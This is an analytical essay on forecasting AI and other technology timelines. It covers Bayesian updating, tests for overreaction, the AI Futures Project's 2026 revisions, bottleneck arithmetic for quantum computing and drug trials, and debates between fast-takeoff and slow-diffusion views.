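
The same is true of the early end of a timeline forecast. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2028. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2028 in that case, the overall chance is 2.9 percent. About two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which calculations within the model would not reveal.

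In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead adjusted their model's forecasts by hand to allow for error. They were forecasting an automated coder, which they defined as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather do without its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model gave a 70 percent chance of one by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with an earlier model, which predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and he was glad he had because his own median of 2030 now looked more accurate to him.

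Forecasting a later date than a model gives makes some sense, because a step the model leaves out usually adds time. But the model's date can also be too late, for reasons nobody has thought of. By November, Lifland expected AI to surpass human AI researchers, a harder milestone than superhuman coding, in 2027. The old model's forecast of 2028 now looks closer than the 2030 he had corrected it to.

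### Predictable changes of mind

A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the example of the model and its rival, she has a 15.6 percent chance of seeing the event and raising her probability for the rival to 64 percent, and an 84.4 percent chance of not seeing it and lowering that probability to 12 percent. The weighted average is 20 percent, the same as her starting probability. If it were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate.

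The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this rule in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). He describes how people try a new system such as GPT-4, and many who hadn't worried about AI causing a catastrophe become much more worried. That makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so soon. But people who give catastrophe a low probability today shouldn't be able to predict that they will react this way. If they are fairly sure that a much better system will arrive in two years and that it would frighten them, they should be more worried now.

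The rule also limits how often forecasts can jump. A person who gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 can give at most a 20 percent chance that she will raise her estimate to 50 percent or more before then. Otherwise, her average future estimate would be above 10 percent.

A Bayesian forecaster can know which direction she will probably update, as long as the likely small reduction in a view's probability and the unlikely large increase balance on average. In the example, she can be 84 percent sure that she will lower the rival view's probability. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) therefore overstates the rule when it says that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update".

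The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose someone thinks a machine has a constant 5 percent chance of arriving in each year. Her median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later for every year without the machine. She could predict this drift, and it wouldn't mean she had made a mistake. Critics who mock a forecast because its date keeps receding therefore need to show that the forecaster's probability for some fixed year was too high.

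### A test for overreaction

Forecasters who change their minds repeatedly may be responding to good evidence or to noise. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to tell the difference on average. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. For someone who updates correctly,

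expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

This follows from the rule about future beliefs. If today's p is the average of tomorrow's possible values, then the average of tomorrow's p² exceeds today's p² by the average squared change. Since uncertainty is p − p², it must fall by the same amount on average. In the example of the rival view, the average squared change and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.036.

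When a forecast starts at 50 percent, its uncertainty is 0.25, and this falls to zero by the time the question is settled. The table shows some ways the forecast can move from 50 percent to a "yes".

| Successive probabilities | Movement | Uncertainty lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 50%, 80%, 50%, 100% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the middle row swings back and forth without becoming any surer, which suggests overreaction. The one in the bottom row moves slowly toward the answer, and someone who does this regularly probably underreacts. A single path isn't enough to prove either, because a sensible person sometimes gets strong evidence for opposite conclusions. The equality holds only on average, so the test needs many questions or many forecasters.

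Careless answers can also look like overreaction. If a stated probability varies randomly around what the person really believes, with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to the measured movement. If σ is five percentage points, twenty quarterly reports would add 0.1, which is 40 percent of the movement a question starting at 50 percent should produce. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, found the same difficulty with a simpler check, which looks for overreaction by testing whether high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. Noise produces that pattern too, since an answer that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time.

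Nobody can run the test properly on the best-known AI forecasters, because most of their published revisions are median dates and the milestones change from one post to the next. It would be enough for them to publish, each year, their probability of one fixed event, such as human-level AI by the end of 2035.

### Carrying a surprise into another field

Suppose that errors in AI and quantum forecasts each have a part that all technology forecasters share and a part specific to the field. The shared part might come from a habit of underestimating investment, for instance. Using the logarithm of the wait, as before,

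AI error = shared part + AI part

quantum error = shared part + quantum part.

We see the AI error but can't tell how much of it was shared. If the parts are independent, errors are about equally large in both fields, and the shared part makes up a fraction s of their variance, the best estimate is that s times the AI error applies to quantum computing. Converting back from logarithms gives

new quantum wait = old quantum wait × (actual AI wait ÷ forecast AI wait)ˢ.

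If an AI milestone arrives in 37 percent of the forecast time and the shared part is 20 percent of the variance, a 15-year quantum forecast becomes 15 × 0.37⁰·², or about 12.3 years.

| Shared part of the variance | New wait after a 15-year forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 years |
| 20% | 12.3 years |
| 50% | 9.1 years |
| 100% | 5.6 years |

Someone who moves the quantum date by the full proportion, to under six years, assumes that forecasters in the two fields make identical errors. At 20 percent, the quantum forecast's typical error shrinks by only about 2 percent, because an AI result contains little information about a quantum computer.

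The 20 percent is illustrative, and no study has measured it. Measuring it would require forecasts made at about the same time in many fields, along with the dates when the milestones arrived, and researchers would have to count overdue milestones too. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from zero would take roughly 100 independent pairs of errors. The 2022 tournament supplied only a handful, and its AI and climate errors were in opposite directions, so the true figure could easily be close to zero.

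*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. The formula can't use this split because it needs forecast errors, and the split only describes how forecasts vary before the outcomes are known. The formula also covers only what an AI surprise reveals about forecasters, and leaves out any help better AI might give to people building quantum computers.

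### Selection, shared causes and wording

One objection to learning from surprises is that people notice only the early arrivals. A forecaster who follows 20 unrelated milestones, and gives each a 7 percent chance of arriving by some date, should see a 77 percent chance that at least one will. If she hears about whichever one arrives and treats it as a 7 percent event, she will raise her confidence in the rival view from 20 percent to 64 percent. The correct figure is about 25 percent, because at least one early arrival was likely under either view.

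Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a whole list of milestones for which AI researchers had predicted dates. Six arrived earlier than the researchers expected and six later. Someone who remembered only the six early ones would have concluded that AI researchers were far too cautious. Counting every milestone on a list fixed beforehand avoids this error. Selection can't explain every surprise, though. If ten of the 20 arrived early, chance would be a very poor explanation.

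Several surprises may also have a single cause. Suppose a second event occurs that again had a 7 percent chance under the forecaster's model and a 50 percent chance under the rival view. If the forecaster treats it as separate evidence, the probability that the rival view is right rises from 64 percent to 93 percent. But if one new training method produced both results, the second was almost certain once the first had happened, so the probability should stay near 64 percent.

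This matters even more when errors in one field are used to adjust forecasts in another. Suppose 20 percent of the variance in forecast errors is common to all technology, 50 percent is common to all AI milestones and 30 percent is specific to each milestone. If one AI milestone arrives in 37 percent of the forecast time, a 15-year quantum forecast drops to 12.3 years. If ten do, it drops only to 11.4, because the extra nine are mostly further evidence that forecasters were wrong about AI. Someone who wrongly assumed that the ten shared only the 20 percent common to all technology would cut the forecast to 7.4 years.

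Finally, the surprise may come from the question's wording. If what happened was easier than what the question described, the forecaster should use the probability she would have given to the easier event. If her model would have given that event a 30 percent chance and the rival view would have given it 70 percent, her confidence in the rival view rises only to 37 percent.

LEAP's "23 percent chance" of rapid progress could cause a false surprise of this kind in 2030, because it was really a forecast of how panelists would vote. Before revising anything, it helps to write down exactly what happened and ask what probability one would have given it.

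### How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project publishes more of its revisions than most forecasters do. Between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines lengthened over the rest of 2025. In 2026 they shortened their timelines. The table shows their median dates for the automated coder.

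| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second change is harder to check, because an impressive model is evidence that AI is improving quickly but weaker evidence of how good AI has to be before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

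By August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differed mainly in their late dates. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070. If there were still no automated coder in 2031, Kokotajlo would have to admit a serious error, but Lifland would hardly need to change his forecast.

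The large surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

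They responded partly by conditioning, which means keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In these, the median date for AI that surpasses human AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. Extending the recent trend instead gave July or September 2027. After considering all of this, every member of the group thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

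Conditioning is the textbook response, but it relies most heavily on the model where the model has just done worst. When fewer than one simulated future in 25 matches the facts, those that do may match for strange reasons. Suppose that in August there was a 10 percent chance that the model had a serious flaw, and a 20 percent chance of a speed-up this large if it did. After November, the chance of a flaw would be at least 36 percent. Lifland and colleagues sensibly looked for what had gone wrong, without reaching strong conclusions, and used several simpler methods alongside the model. But most of those methods extend the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

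Sentinel, a forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, which cut the remaining wait by more than half (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

### Whether the November revisions were too large

The revisions depend on an estimate that METR considers very uncertain. It wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold and AI were still responsible for 80 percent of it, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.24-fold, a much smaller surprise.

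In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI probably contributed little to the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has more reason to give them computing power for experiments, and METR hadn't ruled out this extra computing power as a major cause. In one model he uses, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported, by emoji, that AI had made them up to 12 times faster. He argues that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models.

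As an alternative, Tadepalli cites a survey that asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up, in computing power or colleagues, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Their answers imply that AI makes them about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. If that were also true of Anthropic, the event that Kokotajlo gave a less than 4 percent chance wouldn't have happened, and there would be little to update on. But the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be a little higher than the survey implies. His point about computing power is stronger than his argument from this survey.

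He also argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Some people expect progress to stall after that, because AI would need data from fields where success is harder to measure. The report's results are about equally likely whether or not these people are right, so by Bayes' rule the results shouldn't change their minds about a stall. The report should therefore change the forecast date for an automated AI researcher more than the date for AI that surpasses experts at everything.

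Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI researcher that surpasses humans in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. His main complaint is that many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If so, a large jump in November doesn't show that people gave METR's report too much weight. They may have been catching up on evidence they had ignored, which would also be a failure to update properly.

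LEAP's panelists changed their minds much less, although the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in April and May, before these events. It repeated a question from nine months earlier, asking them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a full level. Some of this movement was probably noise, since so many people made large changes in opposite directions after the same nine months of news.

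The experts gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. Assuming that it does, they gave a median date of 2050, meaning a 50 percent chance by then. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 without that assumption. Their 25 percent chance by 2039 rests on the same assumption and becomes about 20 percent without it, compared with the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent for a similar milestone before 2028.

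Whether the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 should change our trust in these forecasters, but an arrival should change it more than a miss. Suppose we now trust two forecasters equally, and one gives the milestone a 50 percent chance by then while the other gives it 2 percent. Our trust in the first should rise from 50 to 96 percent if the milestone arrives, but fall only to 34 percent if it doesn't, because she considered both outcomes equally likely. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down before then, we will learn little from the result about the accuracy of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

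## How a jump in one technology changes forecasts for others

Better AI can directly help people build quantum computers. The size of this effect depends mostly on how much of the work AI can do, and it needs to be calculated separately from what an AI surprise shows about forecasters.

### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast is a probability stated on the assumption that some other event has happened. Suppose a quantum milestone has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2035 without a jump in AI capabilities, and a 70 percent chance with one. The jump itself has a 30 percent chance of coming before 2030. The overall forecast is

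0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.49, or 49 percent.

News of the jump moves the forecast to 70 percent. If 2030 passes without a jump, the forecast drops to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The 49 percent forecast already allowed for the possibility of the jump, so adding the full 30-point difference to get 79 percent would count part of the jump twice. The more likely the jump seemed beforehand, the less it should change the forecast.

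| Chance of the jump beforehand | Overall forecast | Rise when the jump happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 27 points |
| 30% | 49% | 21 points |
| 60% | 58% | 12 points |
| 90% | 67% | 3 points |

This makes other people's forecasts hard to update. The averages in the 2025 quantum survey, for example, don't show how much AI progress the specialists were assuming, and a specialist who had expected roughly what happened in 2026 has no reason to change her answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, partly because an official can't tell from a bare 20 percent whether any decision would change that probability. Adding one question about AI to the quantum survey would take little effort and be very useful.

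A conditional forecast doesn't show that one event causes the other. AI and quantum computing might advance together because investors put more money into both. The forecaster would still be right to say 70 percent after the jump in AI, but a government that subsidized AI to get a quantum computer might not get one any sooner. AI could even delay quantum computers by drawing away investors and engineers.

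The news may also be ambiguous. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI result amounts to the jump she had in mind, her forecast should be 55 percent, halfway between 40 and 70.

### Treating other technologies as if they stood still

Most timeline forecasts extrapolate one technology and ignore other technologies. Sevilla and Riedel's quantum computing forecast, for instance, used only past qubit counts and error rates. In the example above, a forecaster who ignores the possible AI jump says 40 percent instead of 49, which is a tolerable error for a single milestone.

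The error is much worse for several milestones at once. Take five in different fields, each with a 40 percent chance by 2035 without the AI jump and 70 percent with it, and otherwise unrelated. Someone who ignores the jump calculates the chance of all five as 0.4⁵, or 1 percent. The correct figure is

0.30 × 0.7⁵ + 0.70 × 0.4⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8 percent.

Even a forecaster who correctly gives each of the five milestones a 49 percent chance will get only 2.8 percent for all five if she multiplies the probabilities together. A government that plans for each technology separately will therefore underestimate the chance of facing all of them at once.

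### Forecasts that fail together

Ten forecasts, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, will produce one failure on average. Five or more will fail about 0.16 percent of the time if the forecasts are independent, but 10 percent of the time if a single event with a 10 percent chance would make all ten fail.

In the middle row of the table, there is a 5 percent chance that one event makes every forecast fail. Each forecast also has enough separate risk to bring its total chance of failure to 10 percent.

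| Cause of failure | None fail | One to four fail | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 35% | 65% | 0.16% |
| Half shared, half separate | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| One shared cause | 90% | 0% | 10% |

A forecaster in the bottom row will usually be right more than the 90 percent of the time she claims, because nine times in ten nothing disrupts her forecasts. A good record over a calm period is therefore weak evidence of how accurate her forecasts will be when AI capabilities jump or investment collapses.

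In the middle row, when one forecast fails, there is a 50 percent chance that the shared event caused it. The chance that any other given forecast fails therefore rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent. If the forecasts could fail only from separate causes, it would stay at 10 percent.

Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. They think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence for earlier dates. It adds a little evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents and traders read about the same new models and many of them have also read the computing-power forecasts. If AI progress stalled, all these forecasts could turn out to be too early.

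### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A jump in AI should move the forecast date of something people have to build only by the time it saves in the steps AI speeds up. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which 30 percent is calculation and 70 percent is laboratory work. If AI makes the calculation ten times faster, that part falls from three years to 0.3, but the laboratory work still takes seven, so the whole project takes 7.3 years.

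In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s,

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

| Share of a ten-year project that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7 years |
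| 60% | 7 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |

For the project in the top row, going from AI that is ten times faster to AI that is a thousand times faster saves less than four months, and the total time depends far more on what share of the work AI speeds up.

The formula can also be used to check claims of large speedups. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how much AI could speed up science under different scenarios. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary, reports a gain of about twofold in computational fields with current technology and up to 16-fold in the most favorable case. A project can finish 16 times sooner only if no more than a sixteenth of the work, about 6 percent, still goes at the old speed. That is conceivable in mathematics or software but hard to believe in biology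 or chemistry, where the study found that laboratory work limits the gains.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the seven years of laboratory work are fixed. If better calculation lets researchers skip half their experiments, the project takes 3.8 years. Most of the disagreement about how fast AI will change other technologies is about how often calculation can replace experiments in this way.

### AI decoders and quantum hardware

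Quantum computing already uses AI in decoders, which are programs that run on an ordinary computer and use a quantum computer's error checks to work out which errors probably occurred. A better decoder makes the same qubits more reliable.

In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. DeepMind trained it on simulated errors and then on data from Google's Sycamore quantum processor. It made about 6 percent fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method, which was too slow to be practical, and about 30 percent fewer than a fast one. But AlphaQubit was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine, which produces a new round of checks every microsecond. AlphaQubit 2 met that speed in late 2025 for grids up to 11 qubits wide, but the active logical qubits in Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 are 25 wide.

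We can roughly estimate how much time a better decoder would save. Gidney's active logical qubits each use 1,352 physical qubits. That is 13 steps up in size, and each step makes the logical qubit about ten times more reliable. Suppose a better decoder made each step improve reliability 12 times instead. Twelve steps would then give about the same reliability, and each logical qubit would need 1,152 physical qubits, 15 percent fewer. If the number of physical qubits available doubles every two years, the machine would arrive five to six months sooner.

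That gain is real but small, and engineers still have to make, cool and wire the chips and find out why they fail. AI might help more by finding ways to run Shor's algorithm with fewer qubits. Needing a quarter as many qubits would be equivalent to four years of hardware growth at the same rate, and AI has become good at this kind of work. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum theory by its third day. Proving a conjecture is a different task from reducing the number of qubits an algorithm needs, but both require only thought and computing power.

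A jump in AI should probably change the forecast date for quantum computing mainly by reducing the number of qubits required, and much less by improving the hardware. Gidney doubts that his own estimate of that number can fall another tenfold on the same hardware, so this effect is limited unless AI finds something he missed.

### Drug trials

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how long the physical part of a project can last. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the molecule and chose it in early 2021, after about 18 months of work. On September 9, 2026, the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

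On that schedule, the drug will be approved about nine years after the molecule was chosen. If AI had done the first 18 months of work instantly, the drug would reach patients in about nine years instead of ten and a half. Doctors can't speed up a trial in which they have to watch for many months to see whether patients' lungs get worse.

The length of clinical trials is a strong reason not to expect any particular drug soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that medical progress will speed up. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI picked candidates well enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether it is about the date of one drug or the number of drugs per decade.

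### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and put most of that time back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could then do the same work in about 38, which is about 18 percent faster.

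About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them, as the bottleneck arithmetic implies. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, emphasizes that AI helps much less with lab work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

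A longer backlog of untested ideas doesn't prove that discovery has stalled, because a laboratory with 100 ideas can pick a better one to test than a laboratory with ten, if it can tell which are good. The survey also found scientists moving toward safer questions, which could reduce the number of breakthroughs even as the number of papers grows. The scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A company that sells AI also helped conduct the study.

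OpenAI asked scientists for something closer to a conditional forecast. They had to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of the 250 respondents expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), but "sooner" could mean by only a month. The full study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, covers academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising. Liao, Shan and Chatterji warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

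### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think these bottlenecks will matter much less once AI can do almost all the thinking in research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the systems become ten times cheaper to run and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power. While AI contributes little to research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps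 within one, total effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

They then allow for diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. With both effects, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, where training runs can't get any bigger, effort still grows ten-million-fold, a thousand times that requirement.

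The first half of the argument has held up well. In the trend cited in early 2025, the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. By April 2026, leading forecasters were using a doubling time of about four months.

The allowance for experiments is the weak point, because multiplying the required effort by ten assumes that more thinking can always make up for slow physical work. If it can't, a project that needs seven years of laboratory work will take at least seven years, whether research effort grows a thousandfold or ten-million-fold.

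MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good reply. Once thinking is abundant, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning an experiment and analyzing its results. They could also learn more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually have robots run the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so even if medicine made no progress, the world might still get the century of progress from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology.

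That last point may be right, but it doesn't help predict when a particular machine will be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in drug development and high-energy physics. A forecaster who accepts their argument still has to decide whether progress in quantum hardware will be more like progress in mathematics or in drug development.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how fast AI can change the economy, and a better method removes only the first of these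 limits.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an early example of the gap. Forty percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts the game-playing program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself at computer speed, while Waymo has to learn from trials on real roads, where mistakes can hurt people, so it expands gradually. If most valuable work is like driving, faster computers won't help much.

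Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a smarter AI doesn't shorten the time that a regulator requires doctors to follow patients. This is their best answer to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and they held to it after the AI advances of 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that advanced AI is transformative, but they still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change.

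Their thesis is hard to score. They describe its core as a way of understanding how AI affects society, separate from any particular predicted effect, and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Nearly everyone agrees that organizations change slowly, but a forecaster needs to know how slowly, and "decades" covers a wide range.

Slow diffusion also does little to reduce the risk to encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a May 2026 essay on their site *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology before causing harm. An attacker with one working quantum computer could read a bank's stored messages, while the bank's switch to new encryption depends on the slow organizational change that they describe. If they are right about organizations and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about research, such a computer could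 arrive early, before banks have switched.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is the field where AI's help could compound. Better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, and so on without any new chips. Whether this loop accelerates or fizzles out depends on a single number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and its speed is proportional to that efficiency, each doubling takes

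2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

If r is 2, doublings come increasingly fast until something else limits them, but if r is 0.7, the loop speeds up AI progress early on and then its effect fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that estimates from several kinds of software generally put r above 1, but they give only about even odds that the loop would keep accelerating.

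The simple model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli suspects caused much of the recent speed-up. AI researchers test ideas on chips, and if those tests are essential, AI research has its own bottleneck. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

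*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* sensibly separates faster improvement in AI models from faster change in the rest of the economy. A forecaster could be confident in the first and still doubt the second. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research should therefore move forecast dates for AI a lot, but move those for quantum computing or medicine only as far as the bottlenecks in those fields allow.

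### Observations that would separate the views

More proofs and higher benchmark scores won't settle the dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics to speed up first, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for rapid progress in AI methods, so the mathematical results of autumn 2026 are about equally likely on either view. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI alone can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Those would be good reasons to revise AI dates, but we would learn little from them about laboratories and factories.

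These observations would be more informative:

- **Hardware progress for the same money.** If error rates in quantum computers start falling much faster without a matching rise in spending, AI is probably loosening a physical bottleneck. If spending rises just as fast, money could explain it.
- **Experiments per discovery.** Compressed progress requires researchers to need fewer experiments, or to run them much faster. A backlog of hypotheses that keeps growing for years would count against it, and a backlog that shrinks as laboratories automate would count in its favor.
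- **Success rates in drug trials.** If drugs found with AI pass mid-stage trials far more often than others, better thinking is replacing some of the trial and error. Rentosertib's approval would be only one case.
- **The delay between ability and use.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect many years to pass between AI being able to do a job and most organizations using it for that job. If the delay shrinks to months in regulated fields such as medicine, their view is in trouble.
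- **AI progress with a fixed supply of chips.** If algorithms keep improving faster while a company's computing power for experiments stays flat, the software loop is working. No company is likely to try this on purpose, but a chip shortage might do it for them.

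## The mathematical results of autumn 2026 and the forecasts they upset

Between September and December 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including several that specialists had expected to stay open for a decade or longer. People had written down dates and probabilities beforehand, so we can see how this capability jump changed forecasts for other problems and for encryption.

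### What AI proved, and how people checked it

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down when a flow starts smoothly. The proof shows that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

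The agents built on human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already combined infinitely many layers of flow to produce a breakdown, but the force in their version wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate well. Another proves that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), only some of the results came with Lean proofs, and almost nobody had understood any of the arguments yet. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that AI solved under 10 percent of the problems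 it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700.

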